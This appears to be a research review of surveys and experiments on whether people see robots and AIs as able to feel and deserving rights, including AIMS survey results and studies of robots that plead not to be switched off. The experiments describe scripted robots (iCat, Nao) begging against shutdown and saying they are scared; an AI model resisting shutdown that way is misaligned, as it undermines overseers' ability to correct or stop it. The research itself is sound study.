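| "Robot rights" | Energy, updates, processing collected data, freedom from abuse, a fair trial | 5.02 |
| "Sociopolitical rights" | Voting, holding office, owning property, fair wages, crossing borders, not being terminated | 3.47 |

About 80% agreed that robots should get updates, have access to energy, be able to process the data they collect and not be abused. Most of these "rights" are things a machine needs in order to work, and people can agree that a car should have fuel and regular servicing without thinking it has a right to them. De Graaf and colleagues recognise that respondents may have read the items this way. The result therefore may not mean that support for robot rights was much stronger than Lima found.

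Freedom from abuse was in the same group as updates and energy, with a loading of .71. The researchers suggest that people saw abuse of a robot as damage to someone's property. That is plausible for a neighbour's robot, but it doesn't explain why the right to a fair trial was also in this group, since property doesn't have that right. The analysis shows only that the same people tended to favour these rights, not whether they did so for the same reason.

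#### Feelings as a reason for rights

Respondents also rated how convincing 21 features, such as the ability to feel pain, would be as reasons to grant robots rights if robots had them. The reasons again formed two groups. "Compassion" reasons, such as pain, pleasure, feelings and love, averaged 4.62 out of 7, and "cognition" reasons, such as memory, language, learning and super-intelligence, averaged 3.73.

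So people thought feelings were a better reason for rights than intelligence, which fits the view that moral patiency depends on experience. But the compassion group also included having a conscience, acting independently, and cases where no human can be held responsible for a robot's actions. The cognition group included weak reasons that have little to do with thinking, such as moving around and convenience. Comparing pain alone with intelligence alone could have given a different result.

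The averages also conceal a large disagreement. De Graaf and colleagues sorted the respondents into three clusters by their answers:

| Cluster | People | Compassion reasons | Robot rights | Sociopolitical rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 99 | 5.96 | 6.21 | 5.31 |
| Middle | 245 | 4.90 | 5.19 | 3.34 |
| Least favourable | 93 | 2.47 | 3.32 | 1.84 |

The least favourable cluster, about a fifth of respondents, found even the reasons based on compassion unconvincing and were the most doubtful that robots would ever have emotions. Some may have been unable to take seriously the idea that a robot could suffer, and others may have thought that it would not deserve rights even if it could. People in the middle cluster were more willing to grant sociopolitical rights if they expected future robots to have feelings, but this expectation accounted for only 19% of the differences in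 their willingness.

### Sentient AI beside eight other groups

*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021) reports a survey comparing sentient AI with other possible objects of legal protection. The respondents were 1,061 American adults whom the online panel Prolific selected to be representative. The questionnaire described sentient AI as "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence".

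Respondents rated how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of nine groups, and how much it should, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible"). They also said whether each group includes at least some "persons" whom the law should protect, and whether it should have standing (the right to bring a lawsuit) in at least some cases.

| Group | Protection now | Desired protection | Some are persons | Should have standing |
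|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| People of the next 100 years | 34 | 70 | 64% | 44% |
| People outside the country | 39 | 68 | 80% | 71% |
| Unions | 50 | 68 | 75% | 82% |
| People of the distant future | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |

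People wanted the law to give sentient AI about twice as much protection as they thought it currently did. Corporations were the only group they wanted to protect less than sentient AI, which ranked last for both legal personhood and legal standing.

Answers varied widely around the average of 50. The published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 31 points, so many people must have wanted very little protection and others a great deal. The average therefore doesn't mean that most people chose the middle of the scale because they had no firm view.

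Martínez and Winter suggest that people may see sentient AI as even more neglected than other neglected groups. This depends on dividing the desired level of legal protection by the perceived current level, which gives higher ratios to groups that start low. If the current level is subtracted instead, the published averages show that people wanted 26 more points of protection for sentient AI, compared with 32 for animals, 38 for people of the distant future and 44 for the environment. Only unions had a smaller increase, while people wanted corporations to have less protection than they thought the law gave them. It is also strange to estimate current protection for beings that may not exist, and some respondents may have given a low figure just because no law mentions them.

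Respondents may have taken "persons" in the personhood question to mean human beings. Three-quarters said that unions include at least some persons, and many were presumably thinking of the members. If they read the word that way, their answers about AI are weak evidence of their views on legal personhood. The question about lawsuits was clearer and produced nearly the same result.

In earlier surveys of law professors, about 6% counted some artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law, and just over a third thought there was a reasonable legal basis for giving sentient AI standing. The second figure is close to the public's 35%, which Martínez and Winter take as a sign that lay intuitions match the law. But the professors were judging what existing law allows, while the public was judging what the law should allow, so the match may be a coincidence.

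Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did. The size of the difference is unclear because the published estimate, almost 48 points for each step on a seven-step political scale, is impossible when answers run from 0 to 100.

### The 2021 AIMS survey

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the answers of 1,232 American adults to the first wave of a survey that the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, ran in November and December 2021. The polling company Ipsos recruited the respondents to match the population in age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, and the researchers weighted the results to correct the remaining differences.

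The questionnaire defined "robots/AIs" as "intelligent entities built by humans", with or without a body, that exist now or may exist in the future. Its examples were robots, virtual copies of human brains and computer programs that solve problems. It defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences. It did not define "welfare" or "moral circle", and the researchers acknowledge that some respondents may have misunderstood these terms.

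For most statements, respondents chose one of six answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or "no opinion". The published percentages are the share of those who gave an opinion who at least somewhat agreed, so they overstate agreement among all respondents. On average, between 15% and 18% of respondents chose "no opinion" on the statements about how people should treat AIs, compared with about 4% on the statements about animals.

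The last column of this table shows estimated agreement among all respondents. The estimates apply the average "no opinion" rate for each part of the questionnaire to every statement in that part, so the true figures may differ by a few points.

| Statement, in shortened form | Agreement among people with an opinion | Estimated agreement among everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailing people by threatening AIs they care about is wrong | 87.6% | 72% |
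| Sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy hurting them | 81.6% | 67% |
| It is right to protect sentient AIs from vindictive punishment | 75.8% | 63% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 74.9% | 62% |
| Damaging sentient AIs without their consent is wrong | 67.8% | 56% |
| I support welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59.0% | 48% |
| I support a global ban on developing sentience in AIs | 57.7% | 49% |
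| Sentient AIs deserve to be in the moral circle | 48.3% | 40% |
| I support legal rights for sentient AIs | 37.2% | 30% |
| The welfare of AIs is one of today's most important social issues | 30.3% | 25% |

A majority of people with an opinion supported a ban on machine sentience, but only about half of all respondents did. Counting the undecided also lowers estimated support for legal rights to 30%. That is close to the result of Martínez and Winter's survey, which already counted the undecided and found that about a third favoured personhood or standing.

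Most of the statements specify that the AIs are sentient, so people could agree with them without expecting such machines to exist. The 74.9% therefore measures how many people accept a principle about beings that can suffer, not how many would treat their voice assistant with respect. Some respondents, though, may have ignored the definition and answered about the machines they knew.

The most popular statement is weak evidence of concern for machines. Someone who threatens to destroy a child's robot dog wrongs the child, and a respondent can object to the blackmail for that reason alone. The statement also doesn't mention sentience.

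#### What the researchers had predicted

Before collecting the data, four researchers registered a range for each result that they thought had an 80% chance of containing it. Anthis and colleagues report that two of the nine results on general moral concern fell outside their ranges, both above. The researchers had expected 53% to 80% of respondents to condemn the blackmail, and 7% to 20% to call the welfare of AIs a leading social issue.

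Two misses out of nine is about what anyone should expect from 80% ranges. The result for AI welfare stands out because of its size, at 30.3% against a maximum of 20%. The two researchers whose ranges these are had counted "somewhat agree" as agreement, as the published results do, so the surprise does not come from a difference in counting. (Pauketat and colleagues left out the other two researchers' predictions because they had counted only "agree" and "strongly agree".)

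The answers about AI welfare are hard to take literally. The statement was about "the world today", and only 18% of respondents thought any existing AI was sentient. If about 25% of all respondents agreed, some must have been worried about the welfare of machines they did not believe could feel. Some may have taken "welfare" to mean safe and proper development. Others may simply have been inclined to agree, a risk Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge in a survey devoted to sentient AI.

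In March 2022, before publishing the results, the researchers also asked users of an online forecasting site to predict them. The median forecast was 24.4% support for a ban on sentient AI, less than half the actual 57.7%. These experts and enthusiasts also underestimated the public's sympathy for sentient machines.

### Respect and a ban

Many people must have agreed both that sentient AIs deserve respect and that nobody should create them, though the two views may seem inconsistent. If people with an opinion on both statements answered like everyone else with an opinion, at least 32% of them agreed with both.

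The two views are compatible, because whether to create a being is a different question from how to treat it once it exists. A couple may decide not to have a child who would live in constant pain, and still think that such a child would deserve full care. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on creating machines that might have subjective experience, because they might suffer. His proposal partly inspired the AIMS questions about bans.

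But few respondents seem to have shared his motive. If people wanted a ban mainly to spare machines from suffering, those with the most moral concern for AIs should have been the most likely to support it. Pauketat and colleagues combined support for the ban on sentience with support for bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. This combined support did not correlate with moral consideration of sentient AIs, but it did correlate with seeing AIs as a threat. The other two bans were even more popular, at 63% and 65%, although neither would do much to prevent machine suffering.

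Fear for humans thus explains support for a ban better than sympathy for machines does. Sympathy may still have moved some people, but the correlation might not show it if others supported a ban out of hostility to AIs. To find out, researchers would have to ask people why they want a ban.

Respect for sentient AIs is harder to reconcile with another common answer, that AIs should be subservient to humans. About 80% agreed with this, according to Pauketat and colleagues, though a later analysis by Anthis and colleagues gives 76% for the same wave. More than half of those with an opinion must have wanted both respect for sentient AIs and subservience from AIs. The statement about subservience did not mention sentience, so many people may have been thinking of ordinary machines. Others may have meant the kind of respect a decent employer has for a servant. Support for banning unpaid or forced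 labour by sentient AIs "without their consent" was weaker than support for banning sentience itself. Some people who wanted respect for sentient AIs were probably not thinking of freedom.

### Protection from cruelty, but few powers

In all three surveys that covered several kinds of treatment, people were more willing to protect machines from cruelty than to give them legal or political powers. Lima's participants favoured protection from cruelty but rejected the right to hold assets. De Graaf's respondents supported protecting robots from abuse but not letting them vote. In the AIMS survey, more than twice as many people supported protecting sentient AIs from sadists as giving them legal rights.

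People opposed giving robots rights that companies have, such as owning property and signing contracts, but favoured protecting them from cruelty, which makes most sense for something that can be hurt. Research on mind perception would suggest nearly the opposite, because a robot that can plan but not suffer resembles a company, which can hold those rights but cannot be treated cruelly.

People's views probably depended partly on what each right would require them to give up. Protection from cruelty would only stop people from doing something that few of them want to do. Property and voting rights would give machines power over people, and 69% of AIMS respondents with an opinion thought that AIs might harm future generations. De Graaf's list includes the rights to vote and to copy oneself, and a machine with both could make enough copies of itself to outvote everyone else. People may have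 rejected a right to life for the same reason, since it would take away the owner's power to switch the machine off.

The word "cruelty" also encourages agreement because it implies that the act is wrong, and respondents may feel that defending cruelty amounts to calling themselves cruel. People condemned the stabbing of the robot George even though most doubted that it felt pain, and respondents to Lima's question may likewise have objected to cruelty without believing that robots feel pain. Support for protecting ordinary robots from cruelty is therefore poor evidence that people think robots can suffer. The AIMS results differ because respondents had read in the questionnaire that the victim could suffer.

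Respondents in the AIMS survey were also more willing to support government and company funding for research that protects sentient AIs than to join a demonstration themselves on the AIs' behalf.

### Behind animals and the environment

People gave sentient AIs less moral consideration than animals or the environment in both Martínez and Winter's survey and the 2021 AIMS survey, which used the same statements about the moral circle and welfare for all three. In the 2023 AIMS wave, 91% of people with an opinion put animals in the moral circle and 87% the environment, compared with 45% for sentient AIs. The Sentience Institute found that most answers had changed little by then.

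Martínez and Winter conclude that ordinary people do not consider the capacity for pleasure and pain enough for legal rights. If that capacity were all that mattered, sentient AIs should have ranked with animals and well above rivers and trees. Their results also suggest that people do not consider the capacity to feel necessary, since 61% would let the environment bring a lawsuit and 67% would let a corporation do so.

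Some of the gap may arise because sentient AI is hypothetical, while animals and rivers exist and people can see them being harmed. The figures for people of the distant future, who do not exist yet either, give a rough idea of how much this matters. Respondents wanted less protection for them than for people of the next hundred years, but still 13 points more than for sentient AI. Being human, or at least being alive, seems to matter to respondents apart from existing now. Respondents who could not really imagine a machine with feelings would also have lowered the figure for AI, regardless of what the questionnaire told them to assume.

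People also seem to have thought that machines more like living things deserved more moral concern. AIMS respondents rated how much moral concern they should show for eleven kinds of AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains averaged 3.33, and video game characters averaged 2.46.

People who cared more about animals and the environment also tended to care more about sentient AIs, and vegans were more concerned about AIs than other respondents were. Those who ranked AIs last were therefore generally not people who cared only about animals.

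## Did people act as though a machine could suffer?

In experiments before 2022, many adults hesitated to switch off a robot that pleaded with them, but most still switched it off. People who watched a robot dinosaur being hurt felt sorry for it, but when experimenters told people to give a robot electric shocks or smash one with a hammer, everyone obeyed. Unlike adults, most children in the best-known study said outright that a robot had feelings.

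The surveys and the experiments mostly involved different people and different robots, so they don't establish that adults deny robots' feelings in surveys and then behave as if robots had them. Neither of the two main switching-off experiments reports whether participants thought the robot in front of them could feel.

### Switching off a robot that pleads

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues timed how long people took to switch off iCat, a 38-centimetre robot cat with a movable face. Each participant first played the code-breaking game Mastermind with iCat for eight minutes, while an experimenter controlled it from another room. iCat gave either good or poor suggestions, and either asked politely to make them or insisted it was its turn.

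Participants knew from the instructions that they would have to switch iCat off afterwards, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When they were told to switch it off, iCat begged to stay on. Its speech slowed as they turned the dial, like HAL 9000's during its shutdown in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

All 38 people in the analysis switched iCat off. Those who had played with the polite robot that gave good suggestions took 34.5 seconds on average to do so, almost three times as long as those who had played with the insistent one that gave poor suggestions. In a report by the radio station KAZU (2013), Bartneck recalls participants arguing with the robot and apologising to it.

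The researchers concluded that people saw the clever, agreeable robot as more alive, reasoning that switching off a lifeless thing would not matter. But they inferred this from the delay and do not report asking people whether iCat was alive. People may also hesitate to erase something permanently because it is useful or belongs to someone else. Enjoyment of the game does not explain the delay, since people enjoyed playing with the clever robot less. Only eight people met the version that produced the longest delay, and the researchers advise interpreting the results with great care.

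The iCat experiment could not show whether begging made a difference, because every version of the robot begged. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this question in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* with 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others.

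In one experiment, an experimenter told 85 participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch off a Nao robot if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot replied, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared. Thirteen of the 43 (30%) left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 whose robot said nothing (2%).

Most people who heard the plea switched Nao off anyway, but they took longer to do so:

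| Robot | Average delay in seconds |
|---|---|
| iCat, good suggestions, polite | 34.5 |
| iCat, poor suggestions, polite | 17.7 |
| iCat, good suggestions, insistent | 15.3 |
| iCat, poor suggestions, insistent | 11.8 |
| Nao, kept to the task, objected | 14.4 |
| Nao, sociable, objected | 6.2 |
| Nao, sociable, silent | 5.1 |
| Nao, kept to the task, silent | 4.3 |

The two robots' times are not comparable. The iCat times include the robot's begging, while the Nao times start after its plea and leave out everyone who never tried to switch it off.

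People took longest to switch Nao off when the robot had kept strictly to the task and then suddenly said it was scared. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the outburst didn't fit people's impression of the robot, and that they needed time to make sense of it. If so, the delay reflects confusion as much as pity, and the share of people who left the robot on is better evidence of concern.

Every participant switched iCat off, perhaps because Bartneck's team told them to, whereas Horstmann's team only said they could. Most people seem to follow such an instruction even when they are reluctant. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bartneck and others repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot in place of the human victim. Every participant gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's version, although they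 felt uncomfortable and showed the robot compassion. In another study, everyone obeyed an instruction to destroy a small crawling robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed as they did it.

### Watching a robot being hurt

Bodily reactions are harder to control than answers to a questionnaire. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012) measured people's physiological arousal as they watched two videos of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur. One showed a person treating it affectionately, and the other showed what the researchers called torture. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, 40 volunteers watched Pleo purr and babble when treated kindly, and cry and make choking noises when treated violently.

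The violent video raised arousal more than the friendly one. After the violent video, people reported more negative and fewer positive feelings, and expressed concern for the robot. Some had spent ten minutes with Pleo beforehand, but this made no difference, so their concern did not depend on having grown fond of it.

The comparison shows that people reacted to the violence, but it doesn't show that they thought Pleo was in pain. Crying and choking noises are unpleasant to hear whatever makes them. Viewers may also have been angry with the person in the video. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) reported in *The morality of abusing a robot* that people condemn abuse of a robot about as strongly as abuse of a human.

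A follow-up to the Pleo study added a human dressed in green and a green box as victims, and researchers also scanned viewers' brains. Later summaries of the brain-scanning research differ. *Can You Activate Me?* (2021) reports no difference between human and robot victims in areas that respond to other people's emotions. *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography* (Suzuki, Galli and colleagues, 2015) reports more activity in the right limbic system, which is involved in emotion, when the victim was human. Both summaries could be right if the same areas responded to both victims, but less strongly to the robot.

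Suzuki's team ran an experiment with 15 Japanese students, 12 of them men. They recorded electrical activity at the scalp while the students looked at photographs of human and robot hands, each shown for half a second. In half of the photographs, a knife or similar object was cutting the hand, and in the rest, the object was a short distance from the hand.

Between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the brain's response was larger for the painful pictures, and this effect did not differ significantly between human and robot hands. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds, the painful pictures had a clear effect only for human hands (p = .018, against .381 for robot hands), but the difference between those two effects was not statistically significant (p = .079). With 15 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference at either stage.

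The later response may have come from the students' task. At intervals they had to say whether the picture they had just seen was painful, so they had reason to classify every picture as painful or not, including those of robots. Earlier research had found that the later response weakens when people pay no attention to pain. The students could have classified a picture as "painful" without thinking that a robot was hurt. Pictures of a knife cutting a glove would have helped to test this.

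The students also rated how much pain the owner of each hand was supposedly feeling. They rated painful pictures higher than harmless ones, but the gap was smaller for robot hands. The question presupposed that the owners could feel pain, so the answers do not show that the students believed robots could. Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, note that earlier brain studies had used only a limited range of human and robot images.

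### What children said about a robot in a closet

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) studied 90 American children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that chatted, showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. A hidden operator controlled the robot, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that a person nearby was controlling it.

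An experimenter then interrupted the game during Robovie's turn and said the robot had to go into the closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair, that the experimenter had hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway, and another experimenter interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

| What children said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
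| **Feelings** | | | | |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be sad | 70% | 73% | 46% | 64% |
| **Fairness and harm** | | | | |
| Robovie's complaint about the game was right | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| Stopping its turn was wrong | 70% | 93% | 57% | 73% |
| Putting it in the closet was wrong | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| **Rights** | | | | |
| It should receive pay for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
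| It should have a vote in presidential elections | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| A person cannot own it | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| A person cannot sell it | 17% | 12% | 3% | 11% |

Most children thought that Robovie had feelings and that the experimenter had treated it unfairly, but few thought it had a right not to be property. Similarly, adults in surveys supported protecting robots from cruelty but not giving them political rights.

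Nearly all the children (98%) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and none objected to putting a broom there. The researchers then applied a stricter test, which counted only children who also gave a moral reason, such as fairness, and thought the act would be wrong even in a country where it was normal. By this test, 31% made a moral judgement about Robovie and 74% about a person.

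The 15-year-olds were more sceptical than the younger children, but belief did not decline steadily with age. The 12-year-olds were the most likely to object to the closet and to the interrupted game. Fewer than half of the 15-year-olds said that Robovie had feelings. When the researchers grouped the children by their answers, only 12 of the 30 oldest fell into the two groups with high scores for both mental and social qualities. Kahn and colleagues write that more than half of the 15-year-olds still saw Robovie as a mental, social and partly moral being, which seems too strong given these results. The study included no adults, so we can't tell whether scepticism keeps growing after 15.

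The script may have strongly influenced the interview answers. Robovie had just said that its feelings were hurt, and the study had no comparison group in which Robovie went into the closet quietly. Some of the 60% may have believed what Robovie told them. They would still differ from adults who read that a robot shows emotions and doubt that it has any.

With Robovie, by contrast, children expressed more concern than they acted on. Although 54% said it was wrong to put the robot in the closet, at most 4% said anything while it was happening. They may have been reluctant to contradict an adult in a laboratory. Still, the result shows that people may think someone is mistreating a robot even if they do nothing about it.

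#### AIBO and a living dog

Gail Melson and colleagues had earlier compared children's views of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, with their views of a living dog. According to Kahn and colleagues, 76% of the children gave AIBO moral standing, compared with 86% for the living dog. The figure for AIBO may overstate the children's moral concern for it, because two of the five questions were about whether it would be all right to throw AIBO in the garbage or to destroy it. A child might object to destroying an expensive computer because it would be a waste.

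AIBO owners who wrote about the robot unprompted seldom described it as a moral being. In a study of more than 3,000 online forum posts, owners credited AIBO with mental states in 60% of their comments and with moral standing, which included rights, respect and blame, in only 12%. People rarely discuss a pet's rights in casual conversation, so the 12% probably understates how many owners would have objected to someone hurting their AIBO.

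### Why would people spare a machine they think feels nothing?

There are three main explanations for why people who deny that robots feel may still hesitate to harm them.

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in 1996 that people automatically treat computers and other media as they treat people, an idea known as "computers are social actors". In one of Nass's experiments, a computer taught people some facts in a male or a female voice. Listeners said that the male voice knew more about technology than romance, and that the female voice knew more about romance. Reeves and Nass thought that people respond this way because, for most of human history, only humans behaved in such richly social ways. On this view, a person who hesitates to switch off a pleading robot is acting out of social habit, much like someone who thanks a cash machine, and doesn't believe at any level that the robot feels.

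People may have the impression that a robot is suffering but deny it when asked, because they know that robots are not supposed to feel. This is compatible with the theory that people judge minds by both a fast process and a slow one.

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people treat a robot much as they treat a puppet or an actor in a play. They see a machine, understand that it represents a character, and imagine that they are dealing with the character. An audience at *Hamlet* is horrified when Hamlet kills Polonius, but nobody calls an ambulance for the actor. On this view, someone who pities Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, would be pitying the dinosaur it portrays while knowing that the toy feels nothing.

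The explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | When people should react | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Social habit | Whenever a machine talks or behaves socially, whether or not it seems to suffer | Follow ordinary manners without much thought |
| Unacknowledged belief | Mainly when a machine seems to suffer | Give up something to spare it |
| Depiction | When they are willing to play along | Feel for the character, but stop short of costly help |

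#### Evidence about habit

The iCat results fit the habit explanation fairly well. People hesitated longest over a robot that had been helpful and polite, and returning favours is an ordinary social rule. Reeves and Nass had found that people gave more help to a computer that had done a lot of work for them, although nothing suggested that it could suffer.

The Nao results fit less well. The robot's sociability had no significant effect on how many people left it on, and those who switched off the sociable version, which joked and talked about itself, did so sooner. If social cues trigger the habit, people should have been more reluctant to switch that version off. Horstmann and colleagues still see their results as support for Reeves and Nass, since a plea is itself a social cue, but a theory that counts any cue as social is hard to test.

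Clark and Fischer object that people's responses vary too much to be automatic. When a robot greeted people, 97% responded in the Robovie study, 78% in the lobby of a Danish concert hall and 40% in a laboratory study of a robotic wheelchair. People also change their behaviour from one moment to the next. A Danish woman returned a robot waiter's "Cheers!" and then talked about it to her friends in Danish, which would have been rude in front of a person. These examples count against the claim that everyone responds socially all the time, but habits can vary too, since many people don't return a stranger's greeting.

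#### Evidence about belief

The best evidence for an unacknowledged belief comes from the 14 people who left Nao on. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. One explained that a good person does not want to make "anything or anyone" feel afraid. Others gave reasons unrelated to its feelings, such as curiosity about what it would do next or worry about pressing the wrong button.

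Some of the people who said this may simply have believed that Nao was afraid, since they said so openly. But most people who heard the same plea switched the robot off, and those with strongly negative attitudes toward robots did so about as quickly as if it had made no plea.

The experiments with shocks and the hammer are evidence that people did not secretly hold a strong belief that robots feel pain. If they had been as convinced of the robot's pain as they were of a human's, we would expect some to have refused, as most did in Milgram's version. But their obedience does not rule out a weaker belief, because 40% of Milgram's participants gave the maximum shock to someone they thought was human.

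#### Evidence about depiction

Clark and Fischer support their account with the Robovie interviews, in which 60% of the children said Robovie had feelings but 89% said a person could sell it. These answers make sense if the children were thinking of the character when asked about feelings and of the machine when asked about selling. They also make sense without any pretence, because people buy and sell dogs while believing that dogs have feelings.

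The Pleo study is easier to explain as a reaction to a depiction, since people were watching a film. In an experiment from the 1990s, about 20% of 150 women cried at a five-minute clip from *Steel Magnolias*, and the rest showed bodily signs of sadness. They knew the grieving mother was an actress. Arousal and pity therefore do not show whether viewers thought Pleo could suffer.

The depiction account is less able to explain responses to photographs of a robot's hand. The photographs showed no face, came with no voice or story, and disappeared after half a second, which left viewers little time to imagine a character. If the brain response to them was a form of empathy, it was probably closer to a reflex.

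Severson and Carlson (2010) raised the question of whether children believe robots have minds or only act as if they do. Severson then tested this with 7- and 10-year-olds. When a child said that Pleo could feel, for example, she asked whether they had to pretend that it could. According to Kahn and colleagues, the children's answers showed that they were pretending about a stuffed dog but not about Pleo.

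This is the most direct evidence against the depiction account, at least for children. Clark and Fischer note that children take years to understand how fiction works, and they could reply that a child absorbed in a game may not recognise it as pretence. But these children did recognise pretence with the stuffed dog. Kahn and colleagues add that the children in their own study kept their views throughout a long interview, even when the interviewer challenged them.

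#### What critics said about depiction

Several critics replied to Clark and Fischer in the same journal. *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023) points out that feelings about robots sometimes move people to act, as feelings about fictional characters usually do not. For example, someone might leave Nao switched on because it seems scared, whereas a filmgoer who pities a character doesn't try to help. The commentary suggests two ways to reconcile the depiction account with such cases.

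Other critics went further. Some argued that more general mental processes explain the same behaviour, so people do not need a special way of thinking about depictions to deal with robots. Others thought that people see robots as a separate kind of being, rather than as portrayals of people or animals. The Robovie interviews give this view some support. When interviewers asked whether Robovie was alive, 14% of the children said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not choose, often placing it somewhere in between. But Clark and Fischer think we should expect such answers from people looking at a machine that portrays a living character.

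Participants gave up nothing by leaving Nao on, so their choice is weak evidence that their concern went beyond what people feel for a character in a film. Researchers could test this by requiring people to give up part of their payment to keep a robot running, and by asking them before and after the choice whether the robot was really afraid. If most of those who paid had said no beforehand, that would be much better evidence of an unacknowledged belief than a few seconds' delay in switching Nao off.

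## How much did the answers depend on who was asked and how?

The share of people who saw feelings in machines, or wanted to protect them, depended a good deal on who took part and how researchers worded the questions. In the clearest comparisons, a different sample or one added word changed the results by 3 to 19 percentage points. Rankings seem to have varied less. In the study of eleven robot rights, for example, paid online workers and a smaller sample chosen to resemble the American population ranked the rights in much the same order.

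### National panels and Prolific

The best check on the convenience samples in early studies is a comparison the Sentience Institute ran in November and December 2024. It gave its AIMS questionnaire to 1,099 American adults whom Ipsos recruited from national panels and 1,510 from Prolific, which had also supplied Martínez and Winter's respondents. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report statistically significant differences between the two groups on 82% of the items, even though they had used Prolific's option for a representative sample.

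| | National panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs already exist: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AIs already exist: no | 45% | 64% |
| Sentient AIs already exist: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Sentient AIs are possible: yes | 35% | 41% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Mental capacities of current AIs (0 to 100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Moral concern for various AIs (1 to 5) | 2.94 | 2.51 |
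| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

Even small differences are statistically significant in samples this large, so the 82% shows that differences were common but not that they were large. Apart from experience with AI, the largest difference in the table is in the share who said that no sentient AI exists. Prolific users were more certain that none exists now, but slightly more open to the idea that a machine could be sentient.

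The Prolific sample was also more liberal, less religious and better educated than the national one. Together with age, sex, income and experience with AI, these differences accounted for only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. For mind perception, they predicted higher ratings from the Prolific sample, not the lower ones it gave, because people who read and watched more about AI tended to see more mind in it, and Prolific users did more of both. A researcher with only Prolific data therefore cannot recover the national figure by adjusting for the usual demographic traits.

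Nobody knows what explains the difference. Careless answering in the national panels might explain some of it, since a person who clicks at random on "yes", "no" or "not sure" will say yes a third of the time. But more than a quarter of the panel members would have had to answer at random to raise the share saying yes from 11% to 17%, and AIMS surveys normally remove people who fail an attention check.

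#### What this means for the early studies

If the same gap existed before 2022, studies of online workers understated how much mind and moral concern Americans granted to machines. The 2024 comparison cannot establish that it did, because most of the Prolific sample had talked with an AI by then, while the online workers who judged a photograph of a robot in 2015 had probably never had a long conversation with a machine. Many early studies also recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which attracts different people than Prolific does.

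Students may differ from the public in the opposite direction, being more likely to see AI as sentient, because they are young. In the main 2023 AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues found that 25.6% of adults aged 35 or under thought some existing AI was sentient, compared with 10.7% of those aged 55 or over. No single correction therefore works for all the early convenience samples.

Unrepresentative samples are less of a problem for experiments that assign people to groups at random. The study of George the robot randomly assigned participants to read about either the stabbing or the oiling, so the difference between the two groups can be real even if the sample was not representative. That difference might still be larger or smaller among people of another age or country.

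The national panels are an imperfect standard too, because their members also volunteered to answer surveys. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may differ from other people in ways that demographic quotas don't correct.

### Measuring the tendency to anthropomorphise

In 2010, Adam Waytz, John Cacioppo and Nicholas Epley published a questionnaire to measure how people differ in anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to things that are not human. People answer its 15 items, about animals, natural things and technology, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). One item is "To what extent does the average robot have consciousness?" Another, quoted in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, is "To what extent does a tree have a mind of its own?" The rest concern free will, intentions and emotions.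 The answers add up to a total between 0 and 150.

*Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* reports that respondents also answer 15 control items about ordinary qualities, such as how lethargic the average camera is. These help researchers spot people who give everything high numbers. In *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, younger adults averaged 53 on the main items and older adults 40, but their totals on the control items were almost the same (88 and 87). The younger group's higher scores therefore don't come from a general tendency to give high ratings.

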